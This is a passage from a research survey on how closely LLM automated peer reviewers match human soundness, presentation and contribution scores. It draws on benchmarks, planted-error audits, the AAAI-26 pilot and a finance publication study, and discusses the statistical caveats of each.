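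DeepSeek-V3.2 overrates contribution more than soundness or presentation. Under the neutral prompt, its scores were too high by an average of 0.72 points for contribution, 0.23 for soundness and 0.20 for presentation. When the prompt told it to lower its ratings, the average gap for contribution fell to 0.20.

The standard deviation of the errors, which excludes the average gap and measures how much the errors vary from paper to paper, ranged from 0.42 to 0.48 for soundness, from 0.45 to 0.49 for contribution and from 0.48 to 0.52 for presentation. Under all ten prompts, it was at least as high for presentation as for contribution. The large errors on contribution therefore come mostly from scores that are too high or too low on average, which a user can correct.

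Presentation also had the highest rank correlation under eight of the ten prompts. Averaged over all ten, the rank correlation was 0.34 for presentation and 0.31 for both soundness and contribution. Presentation could have both the largest remaining errors and the highest rank correlation if human presentation scores vary more from paper to paper, since wider variation allows larger errors but also makes papers easier to rank.

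The skeptical prompt, which directed the model's attention to assumptions, missing evidence and exaggerated claims, produced soundness scores that were the closest of the ten to the human scores (error 0.35) but the worst at matching the human ranking of papers (rank correlation 0.23). This would happen if the model gave most papers the same soundness score, close to the human average.

### Comparison with human reviewers and with DeepReviewer

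Qin and colleagues also compared the average distance between the model's score and an individual reviewer's with the distance between two reviewers' scores. For this comparison, they used the prompt that contained only the paper and the form. The two distances were equal for presentation, but the model's distance was 11% larger for soundness and 31% larger for both contribution and the overall score.

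Their results for confidence show how little such a comparison proves. The model also gave the reviewer's confidence score, from 1 to 5. Its scores were closer to an individual reviewer's than another reviewer's were (0.61 points against 0.78), yet their rank correlation with the average human confidence was about zero under every prompt (at most 0.05). The model came close by giving a typical score, without predicting which papers reviewers would feel sure about.

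On these papers, always guessing the average human score would have given a root mean squared error of at most about 0.44 for soundness, 0.51 for presentation and 0.48 for contribution. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors under the neutral prompt were larger, at 0.52, 0.52 and 0.85. Nearly all the other combinations of prompt and criterion also did worse than this constant guess.

But in ranking papers, the general model DeepSeek-V3.2 had caught up with the fine-tuned DeepReviewer. With the neutral prompt, its rank correlations for soundness, presentation and contribution were 0.35, 0.38 and 0.33, compared with 0.32, 0.38 and 0.33 for DeepReviewer on its ICLR 2024 test papers. Qin and colleagues chose to highlight the neutral prompt after seeing that it ranked these same papers best overall, which inflates the result a little. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data may also have included some of the public reviews.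 The two tests used different samples from the same conference, so small differences between the scores are not meaningful.

Some weak conclusions hold in both tests. Without correction, automated reviewers usually make their largest errors on contribution, and general models do so mainly because they score it too generously. Presentation seems slightly easier to rank than soundness or contribution. Its rank correlation was the highest in four of the six results for fine-tuned models in DeepReview-Bench and within about 0.01 of the highest in the other two. Soundness and contribution show no consistent difference.

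Neither study reports the reliability of human scores separately for soundness, presentation and contribution, so even the small lead for presentation could come from more reliable human scores rather than better judgement by the models.

### Results from 2026 systems

Qin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their tables for single criteria cover only DeepSeek-V3.2. For the other three models, they analysed overall scores. No published test seems to compare the strongest models of 2026 with human reviewers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

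*SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning DeepReview-Bench. It combines the benchmark's test papers with older ICLR submissions, 1,786 in total, and correlates each system's final score with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.28 for both versions of CycleReviewer and 0.36 for DeepReviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training on reviews, reached 0.37 on its own and 0.39 with web search.

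Goyal and colleagues' own system, ScholarPeer, reached 0.43. It assigns copies of a model to separate jobs, such as questioning a paper's novelty or checking its methods. These jobs resemble the criteria on a review form, but the published correlations are only for the final score. They also report results for "technical accuracy" and "significance assessment", but those come from another language model judging the quality of the written reviews, without using human criterion scores.

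*PaperCritic* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a reviewer, rewarding it for making sound, substantive points and for finding more of the points in reference reviews. *Soundness* here can also be confused with the soundness of the paper under review. A point is sound if the criticism holds up, so a review of a badly flawed paper can be full of sound points. Another language model rates the points, and on 226 review points from seven ICLR submissions it agreed with human experts (0.624) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.597). A reviewer trained this way may get better at finding errors in papers without predicting human soundness scores any more accurately.

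Two other 2026 studies don't fill the gap either, because both use overall scores. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, asked three open models for overall ratings of 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports rank correlations with human scores ranging from about zero to 0.60, depending on the model, but it used only 50 ICLR papers, too few for precise comparisons.

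*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, lists MMReview's soundness and presentation tests, which measure the two criteria separately. But each test uses 32 papers, and several models probably gave every paper the same score. Neither test covers contribution.

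## Predicting soundness

In the two largest comparisons, DeepReview-Bench and Qin et al.'s test of DeepSeek-V3.2, automated reviewers ranked papers by soundness no more accurately than by contribution. This is surprising because many soundness problems are visible in the paper itself, such as a wrong equation or a number that changes between the abstract and the results.

To score soundness, a reviewer has to find the errors in a paper, judge how serious they are, and convert that judgement into a number. Suppose a proof contains a wrong sign that invalidates the theorem. One reviewer may overlook it. Another may notice it but dismiss it as a typo. A third may call the theorem false in the written review and still give the paper a 3 out of 4. All three scores are too high, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which mistake the reviewer made.

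### Finding planted errors

Researchers usually test error detection by planting known errors in papers and counting how many a reviewer reports. In an early test described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), language models found seven of 13 errors, each planted in a different computer science paper.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as contradictions, and they ranged from subtle to blatant. In mathematics, a flipped sign on a minor term was a subtle error and impossible units for a quantity were a blatant one. Three language models from different companies then judged whether each AI review identified each error.

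The general models received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
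| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford's automated reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, recalculates numbers with code, checks equations with algebra software and opens the cited papers. Opening them helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did at least as well as Skepthical on every type of error, and found 91% of the mathematical and numerical ones.

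OpenReviewer-8B, a small model fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Fang and colleagues got similar results when they tested the fine-tuned models that predict scores on 115 papers. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) had planted one logical error in each paper, such as a conclusion that the results don't support. Retrained versions of CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer reported 2% and 5% of the errors. A later version of the AI Scientist's reviewer, running on a far larger general model, reported 21%, and Fang and colleagues' own ProReviewer reported 27%.

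On DeepReview-Bench, CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer came closer to the human soundness scores than any prompted model. The versions differ, but the contrast suggests that a program can approximate soundness scores while missing nearly all the errors in a paper.

The results also depend heavily on the age of the model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 papers and tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. Giving them the papers' figures as well made them find fewer errors and give higher scores.

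Newer models do much better on text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers eight scientific fields. The best combination of model and reviewing software found 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

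The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions, and its account of which plans the researchers had registered in advance. Without those sentences, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but can notice an omission only by knowing what the paper should contain.

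### Real errors and the AAAI-26 pilot

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 29 real errors in equations and proofs that had led to corrections or retractions of 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to a language model caught more than half of the errors. Some of the models may have been trained on the retraction notices, so they could catch a smaller share of the errors in new papers.

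The largest trial on new papers took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for the experiments. In those two stages, the model could run Python code to test calculations.

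Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, rating statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews had their largest advantage over the human reviews in identifying technical errors, where they averaged 0.67 points higher. But respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38).

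About 47% of the responding committee members agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These opinions come from volunteers who knew which reviews the AI wrote, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. The AI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so authors had less reason to resent them, and the pilot provides no evidence about how well the system would have predicted soundness scores.

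### Whether the criticisms are right

A program can find many errors by flagging many possible problems. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

The best evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents, which could also read the supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones. For those with at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

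| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure. Its criticisms were less often correct, but it made up for this by raising more significant problems. The AI agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. This limit may have helped GPT-5.2 by giving it a good reason to leave out trivial criticisms.

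Some incorrect criticisms came from careless reading. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation that corrected for it. In 37 of their 260 comments on weaknesses, the scientists said the AI had described something as missing when it was in the paper.

LLM reviewers seem especially unreliable when they criticise mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and checked the errors they reported. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these reports were clearly false. But across the leading models, 30% of the reports about mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, and 67% in machine learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical reports with a module of their own reviewer, Skepthical, so the comparison may favour their system. Still, an editor should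 check the mathematics before lowering a soundness score because of a claimed mathematical error.

### Flaws that human reviewers miss

These results complicate the comparison with human soundness scores. In the *Nature* study, only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper. If each of three independent reviewers had a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular flaw, all three would miss it 42% of the time.

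When a model's soundness score is lower than the human one, the humans may be the ones who are wrong. This probably happens fairly often with strong models. In the *Nature* study, about 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. If three reviewers overlook a false theorem and each give the paper a 3 for soundness, a program that finds the mistake and gives a 1 has an error of two points, while one that also overlooks it and gives a 3 has an error of zero.

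But flaws that human reviewers missed can explain only the cases in which the model's score is lower than the human score. DeepSeek-V3.2's average soundness score with the neutral prompt was higher than the human average. A higher score can also be right, because human reviewers sometimes complain about errors that aren't there. To find out who was right, experts would have to check the disputed flaws in the papers on which the scores differ most. Neither DeepReview-Bench nor the DeepSeek test includes such a check.

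### Judging how serious a flaw is

The scientists in the *Nature* study complained most often that the AI was too severe. In 54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses, they wrote that it had criticised something that is normal in the field, and in another 46 that its demands were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such material within the collaboration and journals don't expect them to publish it.

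A program that lowered the soundness score for this would apply a standard that the human reviewers don't use. Human reviewers also forgive some real flaws. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) gives examples of papers that a conference accepted for talks despite low automated scores. The program had found real problems, such as a theory whose assumptions didn't match practice. The human reviewers had often noticed these problems too, but they accepted the papers because the contribution was strong.

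*PaperCritic*, the November 2026 system that learns to find soundness problems, treats whether a criticism is serious as a separate question from whether it is sound. A criticism is *substantive* if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. The system was trained on 23,215 criticisms that humans and GPT-5.2 wrote about 989 ICLR papers. GPT-5.4 rated 27% of them as both sound and substantive, 28% as sound but not substantive, and 45% as wrong or uncertain. Roughly half of the sound criticisms therefore didn't threaten a main claim, so a program that took off points for every sound criticism would score most papers too low.

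During training, PaperCritic writes a list of criticisms and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Let *P* (precision) be the share of its criticisms that are sound and substantive, and *R* (recall) the share of the known sound and substantive criticisms of the paper that it covers. The reward is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. Listing every conceivable complaint raises *R* but lowers *P*, while making one safe criticism does the opposite. The table gives averages over 100 test papers.

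| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic (4 billion parameters) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |

Claude Opus 5, the strongest general model, found far more of the known problems than PaperCritic did. But it was worse at selecting which flaws to raise, and seven out of ten of its criticisms were wrong or didn't matter much.

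GPT-5.4 both supplied the training labels and graded this test, which could favour PaperCritic. However, PaperCritic's lead was larger when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading (44.4% against about 33% for both rivals). It is less clear that the model learned to judge how serious a criticism is. Removing the reward for substantive criticism lowered recall to 35.2% but raised precision to 52.8%. Removing the reward for sound criticism lowered precision to 13.1%, so PaperCritic seems to have learned mainly to avoid false criticisms.

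It also ignores criticisms that depend on other publications. It gives no soundness score, so an editor would still have to decide whether a paper with two substantive criticisms should get a 2 or a 1.

### From criticism to score

Models often fail at this last step. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested an automated reviewer on packages of research material containing claims, code and data. It flagged a flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the score as its scoring rules required. They call this *finding-score decoupling*. The test was small and didn't use ordinary papers, but conference review forms don't specify how a critical flaw should affect the score, so they do even less to keep a model's score consistent with its criticism.

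*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem in a study of journal articles. In several cases, human reviewers gave an article a low score, citing limited significance and weak methods. The language models mentioned similar limitations, but in a more positive tone and without giving low scores.

Models can also notice a flaw but leave it out of the review or count it against the wrong criterion. Fang and colleagues found cases in which ProReviewer had identified the planted error in its notes but did not mention it in the final text. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reports that models sometimes treated unexplained details of a method as a presentation problem, although the researchers had introduced them as a soundness flaw.

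An error doesn't affect the result of a review if the reviewer misses it or doesn't act on it. Dycke and Gurevych compared automated reviews of papers with and without their planted logical errors and found no significant effect. The two models in Alharbi's study gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 to every group of papers, including the clearly rejected ones, which ICLR reviewers had given an average of 3.4. These were overall scores, but a model that scores every group this highly is unlikely to be more selective about soundness.

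In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judgements of soundness directly with human soundness scores. They selected 1,099 ICLR papers whose reviewers largely agreed on soundness, 458 with an average soundness score of 2 or less and 641 with an average of 3 or more. Excluding papers with averages in between should make the task easier. They reduced each paper to its hypothesis and research plan, without the results, and asked 12 models to classify the plan's soundness as high or low. In a stricter prompt, they told the models to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly strong.

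| Model | Low-soundness plans rejected, standard prompt | High-soundness plans approved, standard prompt | Low-soundness plans rejected, strict prompt | High-soundness plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

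With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the plans from papers that reviewers had found unsound. With the strict prompt, they instead rejected too many plans from papers that reviewers had found sound. Average balanced accuracy was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, but the effect of the strict prompt differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every plan.

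The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the reviewers had read the whole paper and may have objected to the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same shortened version the models received. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers considered unsound.

Models do react to obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues planted severe flaws in the plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models struggle with ordinary weak papers, where a reviewer must decide whether several debatable choices warrant a soundness score of 2 or 3.

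### Why checkable errors don't make scores predictable

Soundness seems to be the easiest criterion to check from the paper alone. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws of five types in papers from the previous AAAI conference and ran the pilot's review system on them. The system found 76% of the correctness flaws and 75% of the experimental flaws, compared with 57% for presentation and 45% for significance. A simpler, single-prompt system also did best on correctness (61%) and worst on significance (26%).

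However, the score that a model has to predict depends on which flaws the human reviewers happened to notice and on what their field tolerates, so it isn't a count of errors. It may also reflect how much the reviewers liked the paper in general, as the ACL scores suggested. A model that got better at finding errors would get better at predicting only part of the score, and its predictions could move further from the human scores whenever it found something the reviewers had missed.

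Some flaws aren't visible in the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of research by two AI systems, where some of the research had hidden flaws in its methods. The sample was balanced between sound and flawed work, so guessing would be right about half the time. Judging from the manuscript alone, the auditors were right 53.7% of the time. With the files from the research process, they were right 81.5% of the time. Conference reviewers also usually judge from the manuscript alone, so flaws like these will seldom lower their soundness scores, and a program can match those scores perfectly without detecting the flaws.

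## Predicting novelty, significance and contribution

Originality, significance and contribution may be the hardest scores for an automated reviewer to predict. A reader can find an error in a proof by working through it, but can't tell from the paper alone whether someone has already published the idea or whether anyone will use it. The ICLR results are mixed. On DeepReview-Bench, automated reviewers made their largest errors on contribution, but they ranked papers by contribution about as well as by soundness.

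### What a reviewer has to know

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to a body of earlier work. The same manuscript could deserve a 4 for originality in 2023 and a 1 in 2026.

An LLM reviewer that relies on memory can mistake a derivative paper for a new one if the earlier work appeared after the model's training data ended. It may also mistake an original idea for a familiar one if the training data included the paper itself or later work that built on it.

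Authors also argue for the novelty of their papers, usually by listing their contributions in the introduction and explaining how they differ from earlier work. An LLM reviewer that stays close to the text will therefore tend to praise the paper's novelty. Disputing the claim is harder, because the reviewer has to name an earlier paper with the same idea.

*Significance* depends instead on what a field values. In the invented example of the paper on training with less compute, a literature search could have found the two earlier papers that reviewer B knew, but it couldn't have settled how much the saving in compute matters, which was the paper's main attraction for reviewer A. Search can therefore help directly with novelty but only indirectly with significance, for example by showing how many people work on a problem. Since ICLR's contribution score combines novelty and significance, even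 a perfect search would address only part of it.

### The finance and accounting study

Finance and accounting journals keep their referee reports confidential, so outsiders can't compare an LLM's scores with the referees'. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, compared them with publication outcomes instead. They used GPT-4o to referee papers from the 2024 meeting of the American Finance Association and six 2024 finance meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The model's training data ended three months before the first of these meetings. They checked which papers appeared within two years in the *Journal of Finance*, the *Journal of Financial Economics* or the *Review of Financial Studies*. Of the 276 papers in the main estimate, 18 (6.5%) did.

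A three-sentence prompt asked GPT-4o for a report, a recommendation, an overall score from 0 to 100, and scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. Correctness roughly matches what ICLR calls soundness, and exposition matches presentation. GPT-4o refereed each paper four times in separate sessions, and the scores were averaged.

For each score, they fitted a logistic regression,

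log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* · score + controls,

where *p* is the probability that the paper appears in one of the three journals. The controls are the paper's length, the number of authors, the conference, and three measures of the authors' standing. The score is in standard deviations, so an *α* of 0.69 means that a paper one standard deviation higher has about twice the odds of publication. The table gives *α*, with its *z* value (*α* divided by its standard error) in brackets. A *z* beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

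| Score | GPT-4o, finance | GPT-4o with referee guide, finance | GPT-5, finance | GPT-4o, accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.691 (2.00) | 0.758 (2.16) | 0.677 (2.31) | 1.506 (2.09) |
| Exposition | 0.667 (2.68) | 0.007 (0.03) | 0.490 (1.71) | 1.271 (1.94) |
| Originality | −0.069 (−0.33) | −0.189 (−0.76) | −0.148 (−0.66) | 0.904 (1.62) |
| Significance | −0.141 (−0.56) | −0.228 (−0.97) | 0.389 (1.33) | −0.237 (−0.37) |
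| Overall | 0.495 (2.39) | 0.203 (0.80) | 0.806 (1.88) | 1.558 (2.23) |

In the main test, scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, while those for originality and significance had small coefficients with the wrong sign. GPT-4o's correctness scores were nearly uncorrelated with its scores for originality (0.05) and significance (−0.08). It apparently scored correctness separately from the other two, rather than basing all three scores on one general impression.

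GPT-4o probably hadn't memorized the outcomes. When Lu and colleagues gave it each paper's title and authors and asked about publication, it answered "I don't know" for 90% of the papers.

The overall score predicted publication less well than correctness alone. The pseudo-R², which measures how much a regression improves on one with no predictors, was 0.092 for correctness, 0.096 for exposition and 0.072 for the overall score. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the overall score mixing useful judgements with useless ones, since its correlation with each of the four criteria was between 0.48 and 0.62.

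They next tried to teach GPT-4o what editors want by putting the full text of a 2017 guide for referees before the usual prompt. In the guide, Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer write that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. The originality and significance scores still didn't predict publication, and the overall score no longer did. Evidently, telling a model that importance matters doesn't give it the knowledge to judge importance.

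GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on the same papers. Its training data ended later, so the researchers had already dropped two papers that might have been in that data and whose journals it could name. The accounting test covered 41 papers from two conferences, and five of the papers later appeared in a leading accounting journal. Correctness again predicted publication, exposition nearly did, and originality and significance didn't.

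Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important, and that journals should leave judging contribution to people.

### How much 18 publications can show

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because with only 18 publications the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for significance runs from about −0.64 to 0.35, so a paper scoring one standard deviation higher on significance could have anywhere from half to 1.4 times the odds of publication. For correctness, the interval runs from barely above zero to 1.37. The analysis could easily have missed a modest but useful signal in the significance score.

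A statistically significant result for one score and an insignificant one for another do not prove that the two scores differ. A rough calculation, treating the estimates as independent, gives a *z* of about 1.9 for the differences between correctness and originality and between correctness and significance, just short of the usual threshold. For GPT-5, the difference between correctness and significance has a *z* of only about 0.7, so its significance score may well carry some information.

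The evidence is even weaker for the comparison with the overall score. In the main test, the data favour the correctness regression over the overall one by a likelihood ratio of less than 4, which is weak evidence. With GPT-5, the two pseudo-R² values were almost equal (0.086 and 0.080), and in accounting the overall score did better than correctness (0.280 and 0.248). The accounting regressions also fit six controls and a score to only five publications, so even their significant results need caution. The coefficient for exposition fell from 0.667 to 0.007 when the prompt included the referee guide, with the same papers and model.

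Another problem is that conference committees had already selected all of the papers, presumably looking for important questions. If they rejected most of the unimportant papers, GPT-4o had little variation in importance left to detect. Authors' reputations predict publication among finance working papers in general, but none of the three measures of standing used as controls did so here, which may be a result of this selection. The same selection may have hidden any predictive value in the significance scores.

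GPT-4o's scores also hardly varied. Its originality scores averaged 8.31 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Each paper's score is the average of four runs, so one extra point in a single run raises it by 0.25. Random differences between runs could therefore account for much of the variation.

The outcome measure may be biased against significance. It counts a finance paper published in a leading general economics journal, such as the *American Economic Review*, as a failure, just like an unpublished one, even though those journals are a natural destination for finance papers of unusually broad interest. The two-year window also favours papers that need few revisions, which are probably the clear and careful ones. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with longer lists of finance journals and found the same split, but that doesn't address either problem. Publication is also a yes-or-no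 outcome that depends on editors and on the authors' choice of journal, so the study can't show how closely GPT-4o's scores match those referees would give.

The remaining results, across two models and two fields, consistently show better performance on correctness than on originality and significance. This is a reason to doubt automated significance scores, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative.

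### Novelty scores and general quality

ICLR's 2022 and 2023 review forms allow a more direct test because they had scores for "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", though these also mix two criteria. For each score, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers among those on which reviewers largely agreed, and compared the human scores with those of existing novelty-scoring programs.

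Most of the programs predicted human novelty scores poorly. The AI Scientist's novelty check, which is separate from its reviewer, had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the scores for technical novelty. The exception was RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper's novelty after reading its title and abstract together with similar earlier papers. Its correlations were 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty.

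These figures are inflated because the sample was made up of extremes, so they are not directly comparable with DeepReviewer's much lower 0.33 for contribution. The two groups also nearly matched the split between accepted and rejected papers, with 93.5% agreement for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. When Liu and Zhai kept only the accepted papers, every program's correlation was between −0.15 and 0.15. They conclude that human novelty scores are confounded with general quality, and that RAG-Novelty had mostly recognised good papers.

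That last test shares a weakness with the finance study. Its samples had only 89 and 96 papers, so chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.2, and accepted papers differ less from one another than submissions do.

Differences in general paper quality could explain why DeepReview-Bench found moderate correlations for contribution and the finance study found none. ICLR submissions range from very weak to excellent, so a program that can roughly judge quality can partly predict their contribution scores without knowing what is new. Judging general quality helps less among papers that have already passed a committee. No published study seems to have tested this explanation directly.

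The best counter-evidence comes from a test on research ideas. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) built a novelty scorer to evaluate ideas from their own system. They checked it on 98 ideas about language processing, half written by people and half by AI, which experts had already rated for novelty from 1 to 10. The scorer writes three search queries, picks the ten most similar papers from the results, and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the idea with them.

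The program's novelty scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the experts' average. They differed from an individual expert's score by 1.70 points on average, about the same as the 1.73-point average difference between two experts' scores for the same idea.

But a constant guess might do just as well on distance, and Shen and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report the correlation between two experts on these ideas. For comparison, they cite Jiang and Ng's correlation of 0.41 between human reviewers, which is for overall scores of whole papers. The expert ratings date from 2024, so Claude could have seen them in training. With 98 ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Because an idea has no experiments or proofs, the quality of execution may influence the experts' novelty ratings less than it influences ICLR's.

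### Reviews that seldom question novelty

The text of automated reviews may partly explain the difficulty of predicting contribution. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, had eight models from 2024 and early 2025 review 685 papers that ICLR had rejected. A ninth model labelled each strength and weakness in these reviews and in the human meta-reviews by topic, such as validity, clarity, novelty or impact.

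The models often praised novelty but hardly ever criticised it, although human reviewers criticised it regularly. As a result, their agreement with humans on which papers had a weakness in novelty was low, with F1 scores (the measure PaperCritic also uses) between 0.01 and 0.18, depending on the model. The scores were about 0.3 for impact and about 0.95 for validity. A program that always criticised validity would also score highly, because nearly every review of a rejected paper does so.

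A reviewer that never doubts a paper's novelty will tend to overrate its contribution. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-V3.2 overrated contribution far more than soundness or presentation when given a neutral prompt.

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, also report that AI reviewers have difficulty judging the novelty of methods and theoretical contributions, but do well at checking facts and covering the literature. Their system runs an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in several roles, such as a theorist and an experimentalist, and merges the reviews. It matched 81.8% of the accept-or-reject decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers. They mainly evaluated decisions and review quality, so their finding is weaker evidence about novelty scores than Shin and colleagues' comparison.

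Not every system is this generous. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering five automated reviewers and 600 papers from three conferences, sorted every comment on novelty by its verdict. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of their comments on novelty. SEA, a reviewer fine-tuned on standardised human reviews, did so in 83%, but DeepReviewer did so in only 41% and left the question open in another 35%. Fine-tuning on human reviews can therefore make a reviewer either more generous than humans or less so.

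The human reviews used for comparison may also be changing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, used statistical detection to find ICLR and NeurIPS reviews that people had probably written with AI help. These reviews contained proportionally more summary and less discussion of originality than the others. AI use isn't necessarily the cause, because people who use it may be less thorough reviewers. But if such reviews become common, an automated reviewer could come closer to the average human review by writing less about originality.

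### What PRISM and NovBench measure

Two benchmarks from 2026 directly test comments on novelty, and on both, some automated reviewers do as well as humans or better. Neither benchmark measures whether an automated reviewer gives a paper the right novelty score.

For PRISM, Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues extract each claim about novelty from a review, search Semantic Scholar for earlier papers, and have a language model rate how well each paper supports the claim, from −2 (contradicts it) to 2 (fully supports it). They average the ratings over the three most relevant papers and then over all claims. If the average is *S*, the final score is

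(*S* + 2) / 4,

which runs from 0 to 1. Human reviews scored 0.802. SEA scored 0.854, TreeReview 0.813, Reviewer2 0.800, CycleReviewer 0.789 and DeepReviewer 0.769.

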